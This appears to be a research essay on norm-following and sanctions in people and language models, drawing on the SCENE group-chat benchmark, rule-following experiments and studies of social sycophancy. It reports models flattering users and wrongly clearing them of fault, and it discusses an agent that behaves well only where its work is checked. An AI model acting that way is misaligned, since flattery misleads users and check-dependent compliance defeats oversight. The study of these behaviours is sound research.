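Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a different account in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, which the 2026 paper develops. They model people as if each had a language model in their head. In this model, a person continues a pattern by asking, in effect, what somebody like them does in a situation like this, rather than comparing payoffs.

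In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would also make her less likely to eat the apple, and it would come to mind in many more situations than Bob's request would. Alice doesn't need to estimate a punishment in either case.

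A sanction, on this account, is information from other people that changes which act is more likely. Take a context c, a disapproved act a and an alternative b. A signal s is a sanction if

p(a | c) > p(b | c) but p(a | c, s) < p(b | c, s)

Suppose Dev has just joined Tom's department and is preparing slides that use a colleague's work. There is a 60% chance that he will omit the colleague's name and a 40% chance that he will include it. Over lunch he hears two teammates complain about what Tom did to Anita, and the chance that he will omit the name falls to 20%, while the chance that he will include it rises to 80%. Including the name is now more likely than omitting it, so the complaint is a sanction. Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to sanctions by a weaker condition, which requires only that the disapproved act become less likely, so a fall from 60% to 55% would be enough.

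Tom may never hear about that lunch, and nobody has threatened Dev. In a similar example from the researchers, telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately doesn't punish the prime minister, who can't hear it, but it affects what the friend thinks prime ministers may do. Onlookers can learn from such sanctions even if they never harm the violator, whereas the incentive account requires sanctions to harm the violator.

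The formula alone is too broad. If a teammate tells Dev that the client hates crowded slides, Dev may drop his colleague's name for that reason, although nobody has approved or disapproved of anything. Leibo and colleagues also describe sanctions as words or actions that convey approval or disapproval, and their definition needs both this description and the formula.

They then define normative behaviour as behaviour that a widely shared pattern of sanctioning encourages. Like Douglas and colleagues, and unlike Bicchieri, they leave no room for a norm that nobody enforces. But to follow the norm, a person only needs to have absorbed the pattern. Some norms are explicit rules that people remember and apply. Others, such as how close to stand to someone, are hard to put into words, and people pick them up through repetition. The researchers argue that when the two kinds conflict, people usually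 follow the implicit norm. They compare this to language models, where changing a model's weights changes its behaviour more robustly than giving it instructions does.

Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives affect people, but they claim that pattern completion explains the same behaviour more simply. This makes their theory difficult to test, because somebody who avoids a fine may be calculating the cost or continuing a pattern in which people avoid fines.

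We could distinguish the two accounts with a case in which an onlooker learns something from a sanction but has no reason to fear one. Suppose Dev hears the complaint on his last day, and his remaining slides are for strangers who will never learn whose work he used. If he still becomes more likely to name his colleague, the information in the complaint explains the change better than the threat of a sanction does.

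A model that worked this way could behave well without fearing sanctions, but its behaviour would depend on the reactions it had seen. If nobody objects to Tom's presentation, Dev may learn that people here leave names out. A model could pick up a bad norm in the same way, as easily as it could learn a good one from a complaint.

### Hidden norms in group chats

If sanctions are information, a model should be able to work out an unstated norm from how a group behaves and reacts. *SCENE*, a benchmark by Mateusz Jacniacki and Maksymilian Bilski, tests this in simulated group chats. The model joins three or four characters who follow a norm that nobody tells it about. In one chat, classmates discuss their exam results, and the norm is to answer bad news with a dark joke instead of sympathy. The model can write a message, react to one or stay silent. When it breaks the norm, the others sanction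 it, for example by criticising it directly or mocking it.

Each of six models went through 1,000 episodes of up to eight turns. Jacniacki and Bilski counted a repair if the model apologised, retracted a statement, changed its tone or otherwise backed down within three turns of a sanction. They also correlated how often a model had seen the others follow the norm before its own first breach with how often it went on to break it. A negative correlation in the table means that models that had seen the norm followed more often broke it less.

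| Model | Repair after a sanction | Correlation between earlier demonstrations and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Even the weakest model backed down more often than not. The correlation differed reliably from zero only in Claude and Gemini, the two strongest. This suggests that they also learned from watching the others, but a negative correlation could also arise without any learning. If a norm happens to suit a model's usual style, the model will tend to break it late, after many demonstrations, and seldom again. However, this should affect all six models, and the other four show almost no correlation, so it probably doesn't fully explain the result.

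Models repaired their behaviour after 80.4% of direct rebukes but only 61.4% of mocking ones. Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often don't recognise irony as a sanction. A model might also recognise the mockery and joke back, which the measure would count as a failure to repair. The scoring model identified the assigned kind of sanction in only 71.6% of episodes with a breach, so the exact gap is uncertain. But if models miss some mockery, they may be even worse at noticing avoidance or gossip, which violators often don't see at all.

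Habits from training also made some norms harder for the models to follow. They complied with norms of informal address 99.3% of the time, but with norms of formal address only 64.3% of the time. They also did better when the group wanted long answers than when it wanted short ones. This fits Leibo and colleagues' claim that implicit norms tend to override what the immediate context suggests.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the scenarios, played the other members of the group and scored the results. It may have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the same family, as Jacniacki and Bilski acknowledge. Such a bias can't explain why Claude came first, but it makes Gemini's lead over the open models less certain. The simulated groups also sanctioned the model in over 99% of the episodes in which it broke the norm, whereas real people often let a minor violation pass. A model that did well in these simulations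 might still misread a group that disapproves but says nothing.

The results also don't show whether sanctions change the model's behavior by giving it information or by giving it an incentive. A model that stops offering sympathy after a rebuke may have learned what the group considers appropriate, or it may be avoiding a second rebuke. Because the sanctions were aimed at the model itself, the results don't test the more distinctive claim of the information account, that onlookers learn from sanctions aimed at others. To test that claim, researchers could have the group mock another member for being sympathetic before the model has said anything, and see whether the model avoids offering sympathy.

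### Following a rule that nobody enforces

Sripada and Stich argue that people are intrinsically motivated to comply with norms, meaning that they treat compliance as an end in itself. On their account, people sometimes break norms for selfish reasons and often have selfish reasons to follow them, but they comply substantially more than they would if they cared only about rewards, reputation and the chance of getting caught.

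The philosophers Sripada and Stich take everyday examples from the economist Robert Frank, including tipping at a roadside restaurant one will never visit again and not littering on a lonely beach. A sceptic can invent a selfish motive for each example, so they rely more on experiments. Many people cooperate at their own expense in one-off, anonymous prisoner's dilemmas. Sripada and Stich make a similar claim about enforcement, since people also pay to punish strangers when they have nothing to gain from it.

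Breaking a norm can be hard even when no formal punishment follows. *Normative Feeling* (2024) recounts how the psychologist Stanley Milgram told his students to ask subway passengers for their seats. Most of the students said they couldn't bring themselves to do it, and when Milgram tried, he had trouble too. They may still have feared sanctions, because a passenger might have snapped at them, and embarrassment is itself unpleasant.

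Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) removed nearly every such motive in *Why people follow rules*, a series of online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the main task, participants moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finish line. They started with a dollar and lost five cents every second. Participants read that they would earn the most by moving as fast as possible, but that the rule was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. They were alone and anonymous, and breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

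Waiting cost participants about half of what they could have earned, yet 70% waited. Among those who first answered questions that made the cost clear, 58% waited. Some may have waited out of a habit of stopping at red lights, but about 60% also obeyed when the researchers replaced the light with a cross above a grey waiting area.

Most of these people followed the rule only conditionally. In another experiment, participants said whether they would follow the rule given how many others followed it or disapproved of breaking it. About 23% would follow it whatever the others did or thought. About 30% would follow it only if enough others followed it or disapproved of breaking it, as Bicchieri's account of conditional preferences predicts. 35% of participants followed the rule when at most a fifth of people disapproved of breaking it, compared with 56% when more than four fifths disapproved.

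But even the conditional followers had no sanction to avoid, since the people who disapproved would never find out what they had done. So people can care what others think without expecting them to act on it. A built-in desire for approval could explain this. If people enjoy imagining their friends' approval and dislike imagining their disapproval, they may behave well even when alone at a screen. They would seem to follow the norm for its own sake, but their behavior would change depending on whose approval they wanted.

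In a last experiment, 61% of participants followed the rule when breaking it also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, compared with 55% in a new baseline group. Adding a 10% chance of losing all their earnings for breaking the rule made almost no difference (62%), but a 90% chance raised compliance to 78%.

Somebody who cared only about money would have broken the rule when the chance of punishment was 10%, keeping 90% of the maximum on average instead of about half. At 90%, the same person would have waited. Becker's formula predicts a jump from no compliance to full compliance, but compliance rose by 16 percentage points.

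The stakes were about 50 cents and 12 seconds of waiting, so we can't infer from these figures how many people would give up a bonus to credit Anita. The researchers also set the rule, and some participants may have obeyed out of deference. Gächter and colleagues reply that rules are demands by nature, so the response to a demand is what they wanted to study.

If alignment training gave a model something like this intrinsic motivation, the model should behave the same whether or not anyone could punish it. Some models seem to behave this way. GPT-OSS and Qwen always obeyed the direct command in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing task, even when they faced no fine. But a trained habit or a guess at an unstated penalty would produce the same result.

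### The trouble with complying only to avoid sanctions

People most want to rely on an aligned model where they can't check its work. An agent that prepares reports overnight makes many choices that nobody will review. If it credits Anita only because somebody might object otherwise, it has no reason to credit her when nobody will review that choice. If its developers check more of its work in response, they also teach it which work they don't check.

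Adding penalties can reduce compliance if a system already has other reasons to follow a norm. Okamoto and colleagues cite economic research by Bénabou and Tirole showing that a weak financial incentive can crowd out an intrinsic motivation to follow a norm, as the small fine in the purchasing task may have done.

But intrinsic compliance has its own dangers. Gächter and colleagues point out that following rules can be harmful when the rule is a bad social norm or an order to do something terrible. A system that goes along with whatever others do or think would follow those rules too. Compliance without sanctions is therefore reassuring only if the system follows the right norms and can tell when one of them shouldn't apply.

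### The trouble with not seeing sanctions coming

A system with good motives can still fail to follow norms if it doesn't know how people will react, partly because it has to work out which norms people actually enforce. Leibo and colleagues compare a chatbot to the moderator of an online community, except that the chatbot moderates its own content. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place from a customer-service assistant, and no list of rules covers every such case.

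Suppose an office handbook requires employees to credit their sources and to book meeting rooms through a form. Everyone ignores the form, but nobody wants to work with people who take credit for others' work. An assistant that can't foresee how people react to each violation may remind an employee about the form as insistently as about a missing credit.

Even pointless rules can help people judge whether a group enforces its norms. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes an earlier simulation in which groups with "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, coped better when members lost some confidence in the enforcement of important rules. Each silly rule gives members another chance to see whether the group punishes violators. If Dev's new colleagues tease anyone who uses the wrong mug, he learns that they speak up,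 which helps him anticipate how they might respond to his presentation.

However, expected sanctions are an imperfect guide to which norms people still hold. Nobody enforced the traffic-light rule, yet 90% of the people whom Gächter and colleagues asked considered breaking it at least somewhat inappropriate. A model that assumed people no longer hold unenforced norms would be wrong about this rule.

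The other reason is that a model's advice affects people who do face sanctions. If Priya asks whether to confront Tom in front of the department, a model with impeccable values may tell her to go ahead. Priya, not the model, then has to live with what her colleagues think of that.

### Predicting sanctions without being moved by them

A system can foresee sanctions without fearing them, so the worries about motive and about prediction need not conflict. The table applies the possible combinations to an assistant preparing Tom's slides.

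| | Expected sanctions change its conduct | Expected sanctions don't change its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts sanctions well | Credits Anita only when somebody in the room would object | Always credits her, and can tell Tom who would object if he removed her name |
| Predicts sanctions badly | Credits everyone who ever touched the file, because it expects outrage over any omission | Always credits her, but tells Tom that nobody would mind if he took her name off |

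An assistant that ignores sanctions could also leave Anita out every time, so indifference to punishment is good only in a system that has some better reason to behave well.

The traffic-light experiments show that anticipating sanctions and following norms are separable abilities in people. When researchers told participants that breaking the rule carried a 90% chance of punishment, 22% still broke it, though some may have been gambling that they would escape punishment. In the baseline group, 55% followed the rule even though there was no sanction to predict.

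*SCENE* hints at a similar separation in models. Claude broke the hidden norm and received a sanction in 547 of its 1,000 episodes, so it often failed to foresee the sanction, but it usually backed down afterwards. Reacting to a sanction is different from acting on the expectation of one, but a model can evidently respond well to sanctions it didn't foresee.

Expecting sanctions and following norms may be more closely connected in people than in models. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a single psychological system that lets people detect norms, comply with them and punish those who don't. Children who learn what makes others angry usually learn to avoid it at the same time. Models don't share that upbringing, so we can't assume that improving one ability will improve the other.

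Leibo and colleagues' theory seems to challenge this separation because it makes prediction and action the same operation. Their model of Alice predicts what Alice would do, and that prediction becomes her action. But the prediction depends on whose behaviour the system is predicting. The same network can predict that somebody like Tom would leave Anita out if he thought nobody would notice, and that an honest assistant would include her. Alignment training would then have to keep the model acting as the honest assistant, however well it can predict Tom.

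Even such a model shouldn't ignore sanctions altogether, because a rebuke may be the first sign that it has hurt someone. But it should treat the rebuke as evidence that can be wrong. Suppose Tom's friends invite the assistant into their group chat and mock it for putting Anita's name on the slides. If it apologised and took her name off, that would count as a successful repair under *SCENE*'s measure.

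## What does a person learn who asks a model how others will react?

NormReact's main finding is that language models often forecast harsher reactions to another person's misconduct than people expect. But a model may tell users who ask about their own misconduct that they did nothing wrong, according to research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them too much.

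### Verdicts on the user's own conduct

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *Social Sycophancy* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues gave eight models 2,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The models cleared the writer in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65%.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026), the final version of that study, tested 11 models on a broader set of questions. It defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's "face", or desired self-image, more than is warranted. On the posts that Reddit had condemned, models validated the poster's feelings or perspective 50 percentage points more often than human commenters did, gave indirect advice 57 points more often, and accepted the poster's framing of the problem 34 points more often. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, offering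 validation about as often as people did and accepting the poster's framing less often.

A model that disagrees with Reddit may just have more lenient standards. To rule this out, the researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit had sided with the person who posted, and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's point of view. The models had to answer each version with "at fault" or "not at fault". On average, they answered "not at fault" to both parties in 48% of conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

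This test doesn't fully rule out leniency, because neither of the two allowed answers is that nobody was at fault. The rewriting also removed important details from 52% of the posts, according to Wang's student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (2026). When Wang used only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate fell by 13 points but remained substantial. Wang also found a lower rate for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 (49%) than for DeepSeek-V3 (66%).

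Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the wide range of scores makes it risky to assume that current ones behave the same way.

Researchers have traced this leniency, unlike the harsh forecasts, through the stages of training in at least one small model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often versions of SmolLM3 3B validated posters whom Reddit users had condemned. The rate was 14% for the base model, 62% after fine-tuning on example answers and 52% after preference training. Only about a third of the base model's replies were usable, so its figure is uncertain. Preference training seems to have reduced validation slightly, even though Cheng and colleagues found more validation in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones in common preference datasets.

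### What an affirming answer does to the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In a third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a model set up to be sycophantic or not. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how the affirming replies changed these ratings compared with the critical ones.

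| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In messages to the other person, 50% of participants who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, which are closest to ordinary use. Even there, participants had only one conversation and reported what they intended to do, so we don't know how many went on to apologise.

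The study also had no neutral condition, so the affirming replies may have made people less willing to apologise, the critical replies may have made them more willing, or both. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to create.

The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, so they may leave a user with little idea of how that person will react.

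How lenient a model seems also depends on whom we compare it with. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about the study, explains that the study used the judgments of third parties with no stake in the conflict. It acknowledges that people closer to the user might answer differently. A close friend who heard only Tom's side might clear him as readily as a model does, but unlike the model, the friend would have to see Anita at the next party.

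### One case, two questions

In one post from the forum, the author and some companions couldn't find a bin in a park, so they left their bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The table shows the real verdicts beside invented answers to a NormReact-style question about a man called Mark who did the same.

| Question | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Was I wrong to leave my rubbish there?" | Yes, because visitors should take their rubbish home (real Reddit comment) | No, and the intention to clean up was "commendable" (real GPT-4o reply) |
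| "What would a stranger who saw Mark do?" | Nothing (invented) | Confront him (invented) |

The model's two answers don't contradict each other, because one judges the act and the other predicts what an onlooker would do. In the Cologne experiment, only about one in seven lone passengers said anything to a person who littered in front of them. The most accurate answer for Mark may therefore be that he was wrong but a stranger probably won't say so, which is the opposite of both answers the model gives in this illustration.

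Tact could explain part of the difference. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a theory of polite speech in which speakers balance being informative, being kind and appearing to have the right balance of the two. Leaving out the last part, the value of a reply is

value = w × informativeness + (1 − w) × kindness

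where w is the weight on being informative. Suppose "You should have taken it home" scores 9 for informativeness and 2 for kindness, while "You did your best" scores 3 and 9. With w at 0.7, the frank reply is worth 6.9 and the kind one 4.8. With w at 0.3, they are worth 4.1 and 7.2. The same opinion about littering can therefore produce either answer. When somebody else asks about Mark, there is no need to spare his feelings. That would remove a reason for leniency, but it wouldn't explain why a forecast is harsher than people's.

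Cheng and colleagues tested something close to this by rewriting users' posts in the third person. GPT-4o's excess validation on the condemned posts fell from 76 points to 32, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 51 to 34. But the rate at which the models cleared both sides hardly changed, from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 67% to 68% for Llama.

So tact seems to explain much of the comforting language but little of the verdict. The verdicts may also be lenient because each post gives only the poster's side of the story, including their excuses, and a model may accept that account. NormReact's short scenarios, such as James wearing his brother's underwear, usually include no excuses.

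### Has anyone asked the same models both questions?

No published study appears to have asked the same models both to give a wrongdoer a verdict on an act and to predict how other people would react to that act.

Several studies come close. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) presents forum posts in the first and third person and checks whether the model clears the poster in the first-person version but condemns the same conduct in the third-person one. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) also rewrites dilemmas in the third person, and in another version adds a sentence in which the narrator expresses guilt. Both studies compare the model's verdicts on different versions of the same case.

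*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' own responses to persuasion with their forecasts for other people. Models tended to predict that an argument would not change another person's mind, more so than when they answered for themselves. A change of role could plausibly also affect their forecasts of sanctions.

One model, Llama 4 Scout, was tested in both NormReact and *ELEPHANT* and made both errors. In NormReact, it predicted hostility from strangers far too often. In *ELEPHANT*, it cleared both sides in 56% of conflicts and gave condemned authors 59 points more validation than people did. This is the best evidence that the errors can occur together, although the two studies used different cases.

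Researchers could answer this question by rewriting NormReact's 450 scenarios in the first person and asking for both a verdict and a forecast in each version. The first-person forecast would be the most useful result, because someone like Tom would ask, "What will my coworkers do now that I've taken credit for Anita's work?" The model might overestimate their anger, as it does when the scenario is about someone else, or it might tell Tom that they will understand. Neither line of research has measured which error is more likely.

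### Could harsh forecasts spread pluralistic ignorance?

Rai and colleagues warn of "AI-mediated pluralistic ignorance", in which people who consult models come to overestimate how punitive their communities are. People may then keep following a harmful norm that most of them privately reject.

Suppose 20% of an office's staff would gossip about a colleague who went home at five. Everyone wants to go home at five, and would do so if they expected no more than 30% to gossip. They would all leave if they knew the true figure, but they all stay if a model tells them that 50% would gossip. Nobody then finds out what happens to a person who leaves on time, so nothing corrects the mistake, and it would look as if everybody approved of staying late.

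This can happen on a large scale only if people ask models how others will react, are told to expect a harsh reaction, believe it, and change what they expect of one another.

There is good evidence that people ask models for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI, and nearly a third of US teenagers had talked to it instead of people for "serious conversations". *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports a lower Pew Research Center figure of 12% for US teenagers who turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance. None of these figures measures how often people ask models how others would react.

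Whether a person gets a harsh answer may depend on whose conduct they ask about. NormReact supports expecting a harsh answer to questions about other people's conduct. An employee who asks about leaving at five is asking about their own conduct, and the answer might be reassuring.

There is indirect but fairly strong evidence that people would believe the model's answer. In the experiments on sycophancy, a single exchange changed how people judged their own behaviour. Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* also summarises a 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot, who found that repeated exchanges with AI systems can alter people's social judgments and amplify their biases. However, people rated affirming replies as 9% to 15% better than critical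 ones, so they may be more sceptical of a forecast they don't want to hear.

There is no direct evidence on whether consulting a model changes how people expect others to react. The experiments asked people how right they thought they were and whether they would make amends, but not what they expected others to do. A better test would ask employees, before and after consulting a model, to estimate how many of their colleagues would gossip about a norm violation, then compare those estimates with what the colleagues report. Researchers would also need to check whether any change lasts once people are back among colleagues whose reactions they can see.

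If all the steps hold, models could spread a mistake more effectively than friends do, because models may share their errors about sanctions, as they do about norms. A person who asks a second model may then get the same wrong answer, where a second friend might have corrected it.

The warning is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but the opposite effect is also possible. If models' answers reassure Tom that his colleagues won't mind, he may underestimate the sanctions he faces. Both distortions could even occur in the same office, with people expecting harsh treatment for others and leniency for themselves.

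### Costs in moderation, mediation and surveys

In content moderation, a system that overestimates a community's anger removes posts that members would have tolerated. There can be many such mistakes because most posts are harmless. If 200 of 10,000 posts would anger the community, a system that catches 96% of them but also flags 10% of the rest would flag 192 posts correctly and 980 wrongly. A system that underestimates anger leaves up posts that may drive members away, and the moderators may never learn why those members left.

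In conflict mediation, a forecast that exaggerates how harshly others will react could convince Tom that admitting what he did would ruin him. It could also lead a mediator to overlook people who might help, since models rarely predict that a violator's friends will feel ashamed and want to make amends. If Tom and Anita each consult a model whose answers favor the person asking, the forecasts may instead be too reassuring, and both may arrive expecting an apology.

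Researchers who use models as simulated survey respondents face two problems. Models overestimate how much people punish, so a simulated pilot study may overstate how well gossip or disapproval would enforce a new rule. Models' answers also vary less than people's, which can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Collecting more answers from the model fixes neither problem, but a small survey of real people could reveal both. Underestimating sanctions would be just as misleading in a study of whistleblowing, because a reporting scheme might look safe in the simulation but expose employees who use it to retaliation.
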